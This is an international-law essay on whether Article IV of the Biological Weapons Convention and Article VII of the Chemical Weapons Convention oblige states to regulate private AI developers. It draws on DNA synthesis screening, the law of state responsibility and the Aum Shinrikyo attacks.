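# State due diligence duties over private AI developers under the biological and chemical weapons treaties

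## The two treaties and the question private AI developers raise

Nearly every state in the world has renounced biological and chemical weapons through the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993. The treaties bind states, not companies, and private companies build the most capable AI models, including models that can assist with work in biology and chemistry. However, Article IV of the BWC and Article VII of the CWC require each state party, meaning a state that has accepted the treaty, to take "necessary measures" at home so that people under its authority do not do what the state itself has promised not to do.

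The law is unsettled on whether those measures must include rules for AI developers, and no court, treaty body or government appears to have said that they must. The case for such a duty is therefore an argument by extension from laboratories, chemical plants and DNA sellers to companies that train and release models. Much of it depends on general international law, because the treaties do not specify when a state is responsible for what private people do or how hard it must try to stop them.

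### What the treaties ban and whom they bind

Under Article I of the BWC, states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents, such as bacteria and viruses, or toxins (poisons produced by living things) that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, as the international lawyer Barry de Vries explains in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026). Because the ban depends on an agent's purpose rather than a list of agents, it extends to organisms and techniques that nobody had thought of in 1972. A vaccine laboratory may lawfully keep a small stock of a toxin that would be banned if someone held it to poison people. Article I also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

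Article I of the CWC is wider in one respect, since it expressly bans use as well as development, production, stockpiling and transfer. It also forbids a state to help anyone else do these things. The CWC's definition of a chemical weapon also depends on purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and keeps a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Toxins fall under both treaties. Ricin, which comes from castor beans, is a biological toxin under the BWC and is on the CWC's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals.

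Both treaties have nearly universal membership. *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), counts 189 states parties and four states that have signed without ratifying. *Comoros and Kiribati* (2025), in which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) welcomed the two newest members, also gives 189, but *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute (SIPRI), gives 190. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) counts 193 members of the CWC. When Angola became the 192nd, *Becoming the largest weapon-control treaty*, on the disarmament blog The Trench, named Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan among the states still outside. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, but the gap here is small because UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical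 and biological weapons from non-state actors. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, belong to both treaties.

The treaties differ most in their institutions. The CWC has the OPCW, which receives declarations from governments about their chemicals and chemical industry and sends inspectors to check them. The BWC has no inspectorate. Negotiators tried to add one, but talks on a verification protocol broke down in 2001 when the United States blocked it. The BWC has a small support unit in Geneva and a review conference roughly every five years. A state that suspects another of a violation can seek consultation among the parties or complain to the Security Council. These differences matter less for AI developers, because the OPCW's inspectors visit chemical plants, not software companies, and under the BWC each government is the first judge of its own measures.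 David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, assume in NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that the states parties are responsible for legal implementation and that outside bodies only help.

### AI models and the making of weapons

International bodies now treat AI as part of the biological weapons problem. On 7 December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a BWC working group in Geneva that AI risked dramatically increasing the threat, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Khotcholava's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) had included AI-enabled risks among those that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover. The concern is mostly about access. SIPRI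 judges that AI, synthetic biology and laboratory automation are together making the life sciences faster and open to more people. De Vries, in the Lieber Institute article, adds that AI has already proved able to identify novel biological and chemical weapons, and that automated laboratories which customers run remotely raise problems of jurisdiction. De Vries also thinks that hurdles to making a weapon remain, though they are lower than before. These sources do not measure how much a given model helps a given group, but they do explain why treaties drafted chiefly out of concern about state arsenals now have to deal with capabilities in private hands.

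Lawyers dispute whether a model, or a digital design such as a file containing a genetic sequence, can itself be a banned item. A duty to prevent may matter either way, because someone else may use the model to make something that is undoubtedly banned. Governments already control many objects for this reason. Members of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among exporting countries, restrict sales of certain fermenters, although a brewery's fermenter is not a weapon. These controls do not show that the treaties require them, because a government can adopt export controls out of prudence without believing that it would otherwise be in breach.

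Suppose a company in State A releases a model, and a private group in State B uses it to try to make a banned toxin. Both states are parties to both treaties. Neither government asked for the model or the toxin, and neither knew of the group's plan.

State B's position is fairly simple because the group is on its territory, doing what its criminal law ought to forbid. State A's position is much less simple. Its company made no toxin, nothing dangerous was produced on its soil, and the group might have managed with textbooks or a model from elsewhere. State A can also point out that Article IV of the BWC concerns activity within a state's own territory, jurisdiction or control. But the company is clearly within State A's jurisdiction, and State A may have been the only government able to set conditions before the release. Much could depend on what "releases" means. A company can watch for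 misuse and cut off customers if it runs its model as an online service, but it cannot recall a model it has published for download.

### Two routes to a state's responsibility

The Articles on State Responsibility set out when a state has committed a legal wrong. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed them in 2001, but they are not a treaty. Under Article 2, which the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints in its *International Law Commission Report*, a state commits a wrong when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution means legally treating the act of a person or body as an act of the state.

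A claim against State A could try to attribute the private act itself to the state. The Commission starts from the rule that the conduct of citizens and registered companies is not the state's own, partly to confine responsibility to the state as an organisation and partly out of respect for people who act on their own account. A company's conduct does count as the state's if the law has empowered it to exercise governmental authority and it acts in that capacity, if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. None of these exceptions applies on the facts supposed. It is not enough that the company is incorporated in State A, pays tax there and employs its citizens.

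The other route does not attribute the private act to the state, but holds the state responsible for its own failure to act. An omission can be wrongful, and the omissions of a legislature, ministry or regulator are automatically attributed to the state. In 1923, gunmen on Greek territory killed members of an international commission that was marking the border with Albania, and the League of Nations asked a panel of jurists whether Greece was responsible. They answered that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected to take "all reasonable measures" to prevent it and to pursue the criminals. The International Law Commission gives the example of private individuals seizing an embassy. The host state is not responsible for their actions, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or recover it.

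If the release were attributable to State A, the allegation would be that State A itself had helped to make a weapon. If the claim rests on prevention, the allegation is that State A failed to do something it was bound to do. This is less grave but requires no link between the government and the company, so most of the legal argument about AI developers has to rely on the duty to prevent. The difficulty is proving the second element of Article 2, that State A had an obligation covering AI models and did not meet it.

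Under Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that governs how treaties work, a party may not use its internal law to justify a failure to perform a treaty. State A therefore could not argue in its defence that its statutes gave no ministry power over software, or that its courts treat publishing a model as protected speech. Both weapons treaties let a state act through its own constitutional processes, but that most naturally concerns how the state adopts measures, and it would be odd if it also determined whether the state must adopt any.

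### Obligations of conduct and obligations of result

What counts as a breach depends on the kind of duty. A state breaches an obligation of result if the required outcome does not occur. An obligation of conduct requires a proper effort, so a state can meet it even if the harm occurs. Lawyers usually treat duties to prevent harm by others as obligations of conduct and judge them by due diligence, meaning whether the state made reasonable efforts.

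The European Court of Human Rights has decided cases on both obligations of conduct and obligations of result. *Plattform "Ärzte für das Leben" v. Austria* (1988) concerned the disruption of a demonstration by doctors opposed to abortion. The Court held that a state must take reasonable and appropriate measures to let lawful demonstrations proceed, but cannot guarantee that they will and has wide discretion over the means. In *Colozza v. Italy* (1985), an Italian court had sentenced a man to six years in prison after a trial of which he had no notice. The European Court treated the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result, but it still examined what more Italy could have done, rather than only comparing the required outcome with the actual one. The International Law Commission concluded that the distinction can help in finding a breach but does not decide cases by itself.

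A single treaty article may contain both obligations of result and obligations of conduct. According to NTI's account of the CWC, parties must pass laws that forbid individuals to do what the treaty prohibits, and must name a national authority to deal with the OPCW. These are obligations of result, which a government meets only by doing what is required. But if State A's duty to prevent a determined group from making a toxin were also one of result, the state would be in breach as soon as the toxin existed, however strict its rules for AI companies had been. It is hard to believe that states meant to accept that. If the duty were one of conduct, State A could escape responsibility for a successful attack by showing that its precautions were reasonable. It is less clear whether it could be in breach if the group tried and failed.

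### Reading the word "necessary"

Neither treaty defines "necessary", so its meaning has to come from the general rules of interpretation in Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention. Under Article 4, the Convention itself applies only to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them. The BWC is older than that, and the United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention. The usual answer, which the arbitration firm Aceris Law gives in its guide to the subject, is that the rules on interpretation are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention.

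Article 31 requires a treaty to be interpreted in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in their context and in the light of its object and purpose. The ordinary meaning of "necessary" does not settle whether State A must regulate AI developers. The word can mean indispensable, in which case State A need not regulate them if policing laboratories and suppliers would be enough. It can also mean whatever the task calls for, which is a much more demanding standard.

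The BWC's purpose favours the wider reading, since its preamble says the parties are determined to "exclude completely the possibility" of biological agents being used as weapons. State A can reply from context that Article X protects the exchange of biological science for peaceful ends, and that a background document by the United Nations (2025) says states must carry out the treaty's other duties without hampering economic or technological development. A government that has declined to license AI models would surely rely on this. The argument is a fair objection to placing a heavy burden on useful research, but it is weak support for doing nothing.

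Under Article 31, an interpreter must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means or how to apply it, any later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law between them. For the BWC, the main candidates for such agreement are the understandings that the parties adopt by consensus at their five-yearly Review Conferences. Some of these interpret a provision and others, as UNODA notes, only guide its implementation, so they do not all carry the same weight. Review Conferences have agreed, for example, that Article I covers the use of biological weapons, although its text contains no ban on use. The negotiators left one out to avoid duplicating the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which already prohibited use in war.

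Practice is harder to rely on because, to count under Article 31, it has to show that the parties agree on what the treaty means. One state's AI law shows only what that state thinks wise. Showing agreement would take similar laws in many countries and some sign that governments passed them because they thought the treaty required it.

Article 32 allows recourse to the negotiating records to confirm a reading or to settle one that remains obscure or absurd. Diplomats in 1971 did not discuss AI models, so the records can show at most how broadly they understood the duty. The duty could still cover AI, because the International Law Commission accepts that the meaning of some treaty terms can develop over time. "Necessary" is a natural example, since what it takes to prevent a weapon depends on how people might make one. However, a state answers only for breaches of obligations that bound it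 when it acted, so a court would have to ask what Article IV required of State A on the day the company released its model, not what governments came to expect afterwards.

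## DNA synthesis companies and the duty in Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention

Article IV of the BWC obliges each state party to take "any necessary measures", in accordance with its constitutional processes, to "prohibit and prevent" people from making, acquiring or keeping anything that Article I bans. The duty covers the state's territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. No government appears to have had to defend its AI policy under Article IV. Since 2009, however, governments have discussed what to do about DNA synthesis companies, whose products could also help someone make a biological weapon.

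DNA synthesis companies make and ship genetic material to order, working from a sequence the customer sends as a computer file. Most customers are ordinary researchers, but an order could supply part of a dangerous virus to someone who could not get the virus from a laboratory. Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, argue that states already have a duty to control this trade. If they are right, similar reasoning might apply to companies that supply AI models.

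### The wording of Article IV

Because Article IV refers to constitutional processes, each state can choose the legal form of its measures. UNODA's *Guide to Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023) explains that in some countries a treaty becomes national law on ratification, while others need a statute first. Every party still has to adopt its own measures, because the BWC sets no criminal penalties and names no authority to control transfers. The constitutional processes can be slow. *National Implementation Measures* (Pearson and Sims, 1998) reports that American legislation took from 1973 to 1989, whereas France passed a law against biological weapons in June 1972, twelve years before it joined the treaty. By 1986 the parties were calling on states that had not yet acted to do so "immediately", so they did not treat constitutional procedure as a reason to wait.

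The word "any" in "any necessary measures" is ambiguous. The phrase can mean every measure that proves necessary, or only those measures, if any, that a state finds it needs. Early practice fits the second, weaker meaning. In 1980 the First Review Conference addressed an invitation to parties that "have found it necessary to enact specific legislation", which implies that others had not. Pearson and Sims observe that the word "legislation" does not appear in Article IV. Most states that reported anything had either passed a law giving effect to the Article I bans or decided that their existing laws were enough.

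States still have no agreed list of necessary measures. UNODA leaves the choice to each state, which should consider its legal system, the size of its biological industry and its own assessment of the risks it faces. A government could use this flexibility to justify doing little, but the same flexibility can also make the duty more demanding. If the necessary measures depend on a country's risks, the United States and China cannot judge their duties over AI developers by what would be enough in Comoros.

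"Prohibit" and "prevent" are separate verbs, and a criminal statute on its own only prohibits. To prevent a crime, a state usually has to do something before it happens, such as licensing laboratories or inspecting them. If the threat of punishment were enough, "prevent" would add almost nothing. (Whether it demands success or only a proper effort depends on the law of due diligence.)

Article IV requires states to prevent the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of weapons, but it does not mention assistance with these acts. Article III does, but it binds the state itself and covers only assistance to states, groups of states and international organisations. An AI developer whose model helps a private group therefore does not commit any of the acts listed in Article IV. A rule for developers could fall under Article IV only as a means of preventing the group from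 committing those acts.

Article IV's words on territory and jurisdiction create a further difficulty in the case of State A, whose company released a model that a private group in State B then used to make a toxin. They most naturally describe where the weapon is made, not where the supplier is. On that reading, State A must prevent people from making toxins on its own soil, and this group was abroad. State A's jurisdiction over the company does little to resolve this, because the company made no toxin. A better argument is that a public release also gives the model to State A's own residents, so a duty to prevent misuse at home could require the same rules before release. State B might still struggle to show that Article IV protected it against a weapon made on its own territory, and its lawyers would probably turn instead to the rules on exports under Article III and Resolution 1540.

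UNODA calls Article IV "a complete innovation" because earlier arms control treaties had no direct equivalent. The drafters also left much of the treaty vague. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes*, published online by the *American Journal of International Law* in 2017, traces the treaty's flaws to Cold War compromises among the great powers. The best evidence of what governments thought they had accepted may be the laws that a few of them passed soon afterwards. France in 1972, Britain in 1974 and Australia in 1976 all banned weapons work. But in 1991 the researchers Jozef Goldblat and Thomas Bernauer found that "very few" parties had taken any national measures, and the United Nations could not supply a number because it had mislaid the file.

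### What the Review Conferences added

The parties have built on Article IV at successive Review Conferences. In 1986, at East Germany's suggestion, they noted the importance of laws on the physical protection of laboratories. In 1991 they agreed to report each year on their legislation and other measures, including controls on the export and import of pathogens, but fewer than twenty had responded in any form by the following June. They then turned to private groups, especially after the cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve agent in 1995. The 1996 conference agreed that national measures were needed to keep biological weapons out of terrorist and criminal activity, and the conferences of 2006, 2011 and 2016 asked for penal legislation.

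The *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) sets out these understandings in detail. The parties called for legislative, administrative, judicial and other measures to ensure that the bans work at home and that dangerous agents are secure in laboratories and in transit. They also asked states to apply their laws to their nationals abroad, where their constitutions allow it. The 1991 conference had invited states to consider this only for "natural persons" (human beings), but the 2011 text adds "legal persons", which includes companies. The parties also noted the value of measures to prevent "anyone" from making or acquiring biological weapons. They reaffirmed that Article I covers new work in biology and in "other fields of science relevant to the Convention", a phrase broad enough to include computer science.

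The parties adopted the document by consensus, so it could plausibly count as the kind of later agreement that an interpreter must take into account. But its verbs are mild. The conference "calls upon" states to adopt penal laws, "notes the value" of measures to prevent anyone from acquiring weapons, and "encourages" states to report what they have done. On scientific exchange under Article X, the same delegates recalled that states have a "legal obligation", so they were evidently able to describe a duty when they agreed that one existed. The understandings are good evidence of the kinds of measure that belong under Article IV, but much weaker evidence that a state without one of them is in breach.

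The parties have not updated these understandings recently. The 2022 conference ended without the declaration that normally forms the second part of the final document, according to CBW Events, a website that follows the treaty's meetings. A working group has since negotiated over new text, but it is only a draft. The treaty's secretariat publishes an overview of past understandings, but VERTIC's *Background documents*, a list of sources from a London non-profit, describes it as "a guide only" and refers readers to the conference documents for the authoritative wording.

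### Resolution 1540 and its "related materials"

Resolution 1540 is clearer than Article IV that criminal law is not enough. Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and that prohibit assisting or financing such acts. Paragraph 3 adds a separate duty to take "effective measures to establish domestic controls" that prevent proliferation, including measures to account for and secure sensitive items, border checks and export controls. A state with no control over suppliers would therefore breach paragraph 3 even if its criminal laws satisfied paragraph 2.

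The controls in paragraph 3 must extend to "related materials", which a footnote in the resolution defines as "materials, equipment and technology" that could serve the design, development, production or use of the weapons. The item must also be covered by a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement, or appear on a national control list. The references to technology and design give some support for including AI models, but a state that has never listed them can fairly argue that they are not related materials.

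Export control lists already cover some information. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, report that growth in biotechnology has increased the volume of transfers subject to export controls, particularly transfers of software and technology. Governments therefore accept that they can control files as well as equipment such as fermenters. It is doubtful that a general AI model is a listed item merely because it could produce some of the same information on request.

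The duty in paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 may still be wider than the definition of "related materials", since it requires controls "including" those over such materials. The Security Council also called on states in 2016 and 2022 to take account of rapid advances in science and technology. Resolution 1540 cannot amend the BWC, but it binds all the BWC's parties and is a relevant rule when a court interprets Article IV. The Seventh Review Conference described the resolution as consistent with the BWC.

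### The argument for screening DNA orders

Alexanian and colleagues first argue that the weapons treaties cover synthetic DNA. Article I bans agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers a virus built from purchased DNA just as it covers one taken from an animal. The Review Conferences have said that the ban also covers components and artificially created agents. The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the law on the use of force and on armed conflict applies to weapons of every kind. This part of the argument is convincing and not very controversial.

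Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids transfers of banned items, and Article IV requires states to take the measures necessary to implement the ban. Security Council Resolution 1540 also requires domestic controls, and the Chemical Weapons Convention imposes a similar duty for toxic chemicals. If synthetic DNA can be a route to a banned agent, these controls should cover it. They must also distinguish dangerous orders from harmless ones, because Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention protects peaceful biology.

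The treaties ban hostile purposes, not DNA itself, and a customer who wants a weapon is unlikely to admit it. A company therefore needs another way to judge the customer's intentions. Alexanian and colleagues propose that it compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check whether the customer is a plausible user. Most orders go through without delay. Staff examine the few that raise concern, usually find a legitimate reason for them and refuse the rest. Without screening, the argument goes, a state must either let companies fill every order without considering the risk, contrary to Article IV, or treat every order as suspect, contrary to Article X.

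The argument has to overcome a reading of Article I that the chapter calls "minimalist". On this reading, any peaceful justification for having a material, however slight, takes it outside the ban, so Article IV gives a state no reason to restrict it. Alexanian and colleagues reply that in practice governments weigh the benefits of risky research against its dangers and impose extra rules where the dangers are serious. They are surely right to reject this reading. A vaccine laboratory holds its pathogens for peaceful purposes, yet the parties have treated laboratory security as part of Article IV since 1986.

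The argument is weaker when it moves from a duty to control synthetic DNA to a duty to require screening. The choice between filling every order blindly and suspecting every customer leaves out other options, such as selling certain sequences only to registered institutions. The chapter also describes screening in some places as "consistent with" a state's obligations and in others as something states should require in order to comply with them. These claims differ, since a treaty is consistent with many policies it does not require. Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that no Review Conference agreement specifically addresses screening. They propose one for the next conference, but even their draft only "calls upon" states to act.

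### How governments treat synthetic DNA

State practice might fill this gap. Every country that Alexanian and colleagues know to have synthesis companies controls the export of some genetic material. These include Australia, Canada, China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and all of the European Union. The evidence for other countries is thinner. A 2022 review for the Security Council found that 40% of UN members had export control lists for biological materials, from which Alexanian and colleagues infer that up to 40% of BWC parties may control exports of synthetic DNA. The share could be lower because a list can include whole organisms but not their genes.

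Domestic sales are much less likely to face controls. The relevant domestic lists in Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea do not expressly include synthetic DNA. Laws in Canada, Germany and Switzerland appear broad enough to cover it, but the accompanying lists do not. The exceptions include the United States, France, Denmark, South Africa and the United Kingdom, where anyone must notify the government before keeping or using certain sequences.

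Alexanian and colleagues call the difference between export and domestic rules unjustified, since people can misuse DNA on either side of a border. That is a good reason to change the rules, but the difference is a problem for the argument that Article IV already requires domestic controls. State practice supports that reading only if it shows agreement about the treaty's meaning, and most countries with a DNA synthesis industry lack the domestic controls that Article IV supposedly requires. Export controls are more common, but governments may have adopted them because of Resolution 1540 or membership of the Australia Group. Hungary is a rare case in which the motive is on record. Its decree requires people who make, store, use or transfer controlled organisms, including listed genetic material, to notify the authorities, and according to its title, the decree implements the BWC.

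Screening began with the companies. Two industry groups published codes in 2009, and one of them, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, now has 34 members in nine countries. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010. A 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, which affects foreign sellers too, because many supply American laboratories. Britain also published guidance in 2024. As of January 2026, New Zealand had a bill that would make screening compulsory, and the European Commission had proposed rules that refer to screening.

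Diplomats have supported screening without agreeing that it is a duty. At the 2011 Review Conference, Britain described it as relevant to implementing Article IV. Germany also spoke favourably of the companies' screening but concluded that its existing law on genetic engineering was enough to deter anyone seeking a weapon. In their chapter, Alexanian and colleagues also treat the wide support among companies, scientists and non-profits as possible evidence of state practice. That goes too far, since private bodies cannot make a treaty's parties agree to something. The chapter gives no example of one government accusing another of breaching Article IV by leaving screening voluntary.

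### The narrow and broad readings

Germany's position in 2011 was close to a narrow reading of Article IV, under which a state must make weapons work a crime and enforce the ban. Goldblat and Bernauer similarly wrote in 1991 that national measures must specify what people may not do and provide for the trial and punishment of offenders. The early statutes fit this reading. It is also attractive because a government can tell from its criminal code whether it has complied.

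On the broad reading, a state must also regulate people who have no hostile purpose but whose goods or services could give someone else the means to make a weapon. The word "prevent" supports this reading, as does the preamble's aim of excluding the possibility of biological weapons completely. The best evidence is that the parties have repeatedly asked for laws to keep intruders out of laboratories. These requests are hard to explain on the narrow reading, since a scientist who leaves a freezer unlocked has not tried to make a weapon.

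The broad reading is therefore the better one, but it does not necessarily extend to AI developers. The specific controls the parties have endorsed mostly concern dangerous agents and toxins, or the places that hold them. A laboratory has the pathogen and a synthesis company can make a piece of it, whereas an AI developer may have no pathogen and no means of making any part of one. The duty needs some limit, since a duty to regulate every source of useful knowledge would cover textbooks and university courses.

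In 2011 the parties noted the value of voluntary codes of conduct and of training people who have "the knowledge or capacity to modify" dangerous agents. They did not suggest licensing these people. A government that prefers voluntary commitments from AI companies could cite this. Critics could reply that the parties were thinking of trained scientists, who are few and have usually spent years in institutions that can supervise them. A capable model could give anyone with an internet connection some of the same knowledge or capacity, and training or codes of conduct will do little to stop an unknown user from misusing it.

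### From DNA sellers to AI developers

The first step in the argument about DNA does not carry over to AI. Synthetic DNA is a physical material that may become a component of a banned agent. A model is software, and a general-purpose model is not equipment designed for hostile use. An advocate of AI regulation therefore has to rely on the duty to prevent other people's acts, without first showing that the product comes under the ban. This is possible, as the laboratory example shows, but causation then matters more, because State A could ask how much the model contributed to the attempt in State B.

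Official thinking about the BWC has not developed this idea far. UNODA advises governments to consult biotechnology firms and "relevant corporate/industrial entities" about implementation, but its non-exhaustive list does not name AI companies. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that AI could contribute to developing transmissible agents, but they focus mainly on AI as a tool that governments could use to monitor laboratory records or classify exports.

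Screening also depends on having a customer to check. A DNA synthesis company knows what each buyer wants and where to send it. An AI company that runs its model as an online service can also check its customers, but its task is harder because it has to judge an enormous number of conversations, most of them less clear in purpose than an order for a gene. If the company publishes the model for download, it has no customers to check and can't block a few dangerous requests while allowing the rest. State A would have to decide before the release whether to allow it for everyone or prohibit it, unless the company can first remove the model's dangerous abilities.

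The methods of DNA screening are fairly well established. Under an international standard published in 2024, companies that receive a concerning order should obtain a written account of the intended use, confirm that the customer has proper safety and security controls, and check the customer's institution or research record. Some disagreements remain. The two industry codes of 2009 differed over whether software alone could clear an order or a human expert had to review it. Alexanian and colleagues want screening to move from lists of pathogens towards dangerous biological functions, partly because AI could help people evade the lists.

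There is no comparable agreement about how to test an AI model for dangerous biological abilities, or about what result should stop a release. It would therefore be hard to find State A in breach for failing to require a particular test, but easier to criticise a government that had never asked its developers to test anything. The lack of a settled method is a poor reason not to test, since synthesis companies began screening fifteen years before the international standard appeared.

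State A might argue that rules for AI are unnecessary if it controls DNA synthesis, the step that turns a digital design into a physical thing. American policy has partly followed this approach. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, included provisions on DNA screening. In 2024 a group of scientists who design proteins with AI pledged to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. The argument has some force, but State A can use it only if it requires screening, which most states do not. Screening also does not stop people from extracting toxins from plants.

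### Article X and peaceful science

Article X requires parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses of biology, and gives them a right to take part in it. They must also implement the whole treaty, including Article IV, without hampering one another's economic and technological development. Many developing countries regard these commitments as an essential part of the bargain, and some have long objected that Western export controls discriminate against them. Iran told a BWC meeting in 2015 that new science must not become a pretext for trade restrictions. The Non-Aligned Movement, which speaks for most of the treaty's parties, accepted in a working paper that synthetic biology needs regulation, provided the rules do not hamper legitimate science. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group*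 (2025) records that the parties decided in 2022 to develop a mechanism to support cooperation under Article X.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI models. Article X protects exchange for the peaceful use of biological agents and toxins. A protein design model fits that description better than a general chatbot, since most uses of a chatbot have nothing to do with biology. The article's wider language about economic and technological development might protect both. Even then, Article X does not make every cost to industry unlawful. Alexanian and colleagues sensibly read it as requiring controls that reasonably distinguish between peaceful and prohibited uses.

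A rule requiring developers to test their most capable models for specific biological dangers before release would probably meet that standard. A ban on any model that can discuss virology would not, because it would deprive doctors and researchers of a useful tool to stop a very small number of criminals. Rules that withheld models from particular countries would be easier to challenge, since the Seventh Review Conference urged states with advanced biotechnology to share it on an "equal and non-discriminatory basis". Downloadable models are the hardest case because developers can do the least to stop their misuse, but a university in a poor country may depend on them because it can run and adapt them without paying an American or Chinese company for access.

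## Aum Shinrikyo and the duty to legislate in Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and killed people with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995. By then Japan had belonged to the BWC for more than a decade, but the CWC was not yet in force. The case therefore shows how other governments reacted when a BWC party failed to stop a private weapons programme, and what a country's law could look like before Article VII of the CWC obliged states to legislate.

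### The attacks and Japanese law at the time

The cult's biological weapons failed. In 1993 its members released anthrax spores over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died but no people were harmed, according to *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, from The Strategist, an Australian policy website. Sarin was far deadlier. Members released it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people and injuring about 140, and on Tokyo subway trains on 20 March 1995, killing 13 and injuring more than 5,800, according to *Other Violent Incidents*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice.

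United Nations records show that Japan joined the BWC in June 1982. That year, Japan passed an implementing law that makes producing biological weapons a crime. The equivalent ban on chemical weapons dates only from 1995, according to a United Nations summary of Japanese legislation. Before then, making or keeping sarin does not appear to have been an offence in itself.

Japan did not ban sarin until 1995, but it could still prosecute Aum Shinrikyo for earlier acts. A court convicted the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, over the attacks and over a sarin plant that the cult had nearly completed by December 1994. The ban came too late to apply to the plant, so that conviction must have rested on older law, presumably the law against preparing for murder. But a prosecutor using such a law has to prove a plan to kill. Under a ban on sarin itself, the police can act once they find the chemical, whatever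 its owner intends to do with it.

Japan enacted its Chemical Weapons Prohibition Law on 5 April 1995, sixteen days after the subway attack. *Chemical Weapons*, from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, explains that controls on sarin and similar chemicals took effect a month later, two years before the CWC did. The law bans the manufacture, possession and transfer of chemical weapons, and regulates businesses that lawfully make or use certain chemicals. Parliament passed a separate act on sarin the same year. In September Japan became the 38th state to ratify the CWC, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs credits the attack with speeding up ratification. Officials can hardly have drafted the main law in sixteen days, so the attack probably sped up a reform that Japan was already preparing.

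An earlier law would probably not have been enough. On 1 January 1995 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported on its front page that investigators had found traces of sarin in the soil outside one of the cult's buildings. The police did not raid the site until after the subway attack, nearly three months later, and were heavily criticized for the delay, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ). Hirata (2001), a Japanese lawyer who belonged to a group opposing the harm done by the cult, called on the authorities to make full use of existing laws against such groups and to stop treating their religious status as a reason not to act. If the police could have acted sooner under those laws, Japan's main failure was in enforcement, which a duty to legislate does not fix.

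### What the silence of other governments proves

No state appears to have alleged that Japan breached either treaty. The lack of allegations over the sarin attacks has no bearing on Article VII, because the CWC did not enter into force until 29 April 1997. Japan had signed it in 1993, but a state that has only signed a treaty does not yet have to pass the laws it requires and must only avoid defeating its purpose.

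The other parties' silence about the biological programme is more interesting, since Article IV of the BWC did bind Japan. They must have learned of the programme before long, and the Government of Japan (2010) itself summarised the alleged use of biological weapons by religious cults on its territory in a working paper for a BWC meeting. If the parties had believed that Article IV requires states to succeed in preventing such acts, they could have called the anthrax release a breach. Their silence fits better with the view that Article IV requires a proper effort.

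But the silence is weak evidence even for that. Silence counts legally only when circumstances call for a reaction, and other governments had little reason to react here. Any victims of the anthrax release were in Japan, and the programme had failed. By the time its details were public, Japan was prosecuting the members responsible. A complaint would have embarrassed a friendly government and achieved nothing. The silence does not show that Japan had met its duty, because nobody with the authority to decide that question ever examined it.

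Japan's reforms do not amount to an admission either. A government may tighten its laws after a disaster because the public demands it, without believing the old laws were unlawful. Japan was still improving its BWC legislation in 2006, when its submission to that year's Review Conference, *Actions, Measures or Other Steps That Japan Has Taken* (2006), reported that parliament was considering a bill to extend the punishments.

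### The three duties in Article VII(1)

Article VII of the CWC begins with a general duty to "adopt the necessary measures to implement its obligations under this Convention", then lists three specific duties after the words "in particular" (OPCW, *Article VII*).

Under subparagraph (a), a state must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the treaty forbids states to do. It must also enact penal legislation. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, published on its Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, explains that the negotiators understood "penal" to include civil and administrative penalties as well as criminal ones. A regulator's power to fine a company could therefore be enough. This is only one party's view, but the United States took part in the negotiations and is home to many of the leading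 AI developers.

Subparagraph (b) requires a state to "not permit" banned activity in places it controls without having legal jurisdiction over them, such as occupied territory. This will rarely matter for AI companies.

Subparagraph (c) requires a state to apply its penal law to its nationals abroad. The Aum Shinrikyo cult, for example, bought a sheep station in Western Australia in 1993 and tested sarin on the animals. If the CWC had been in force, Australia would have needed a law against the tests because they happened on its territory, and Japan would have needed one that applied to any Japanese citizens involved.

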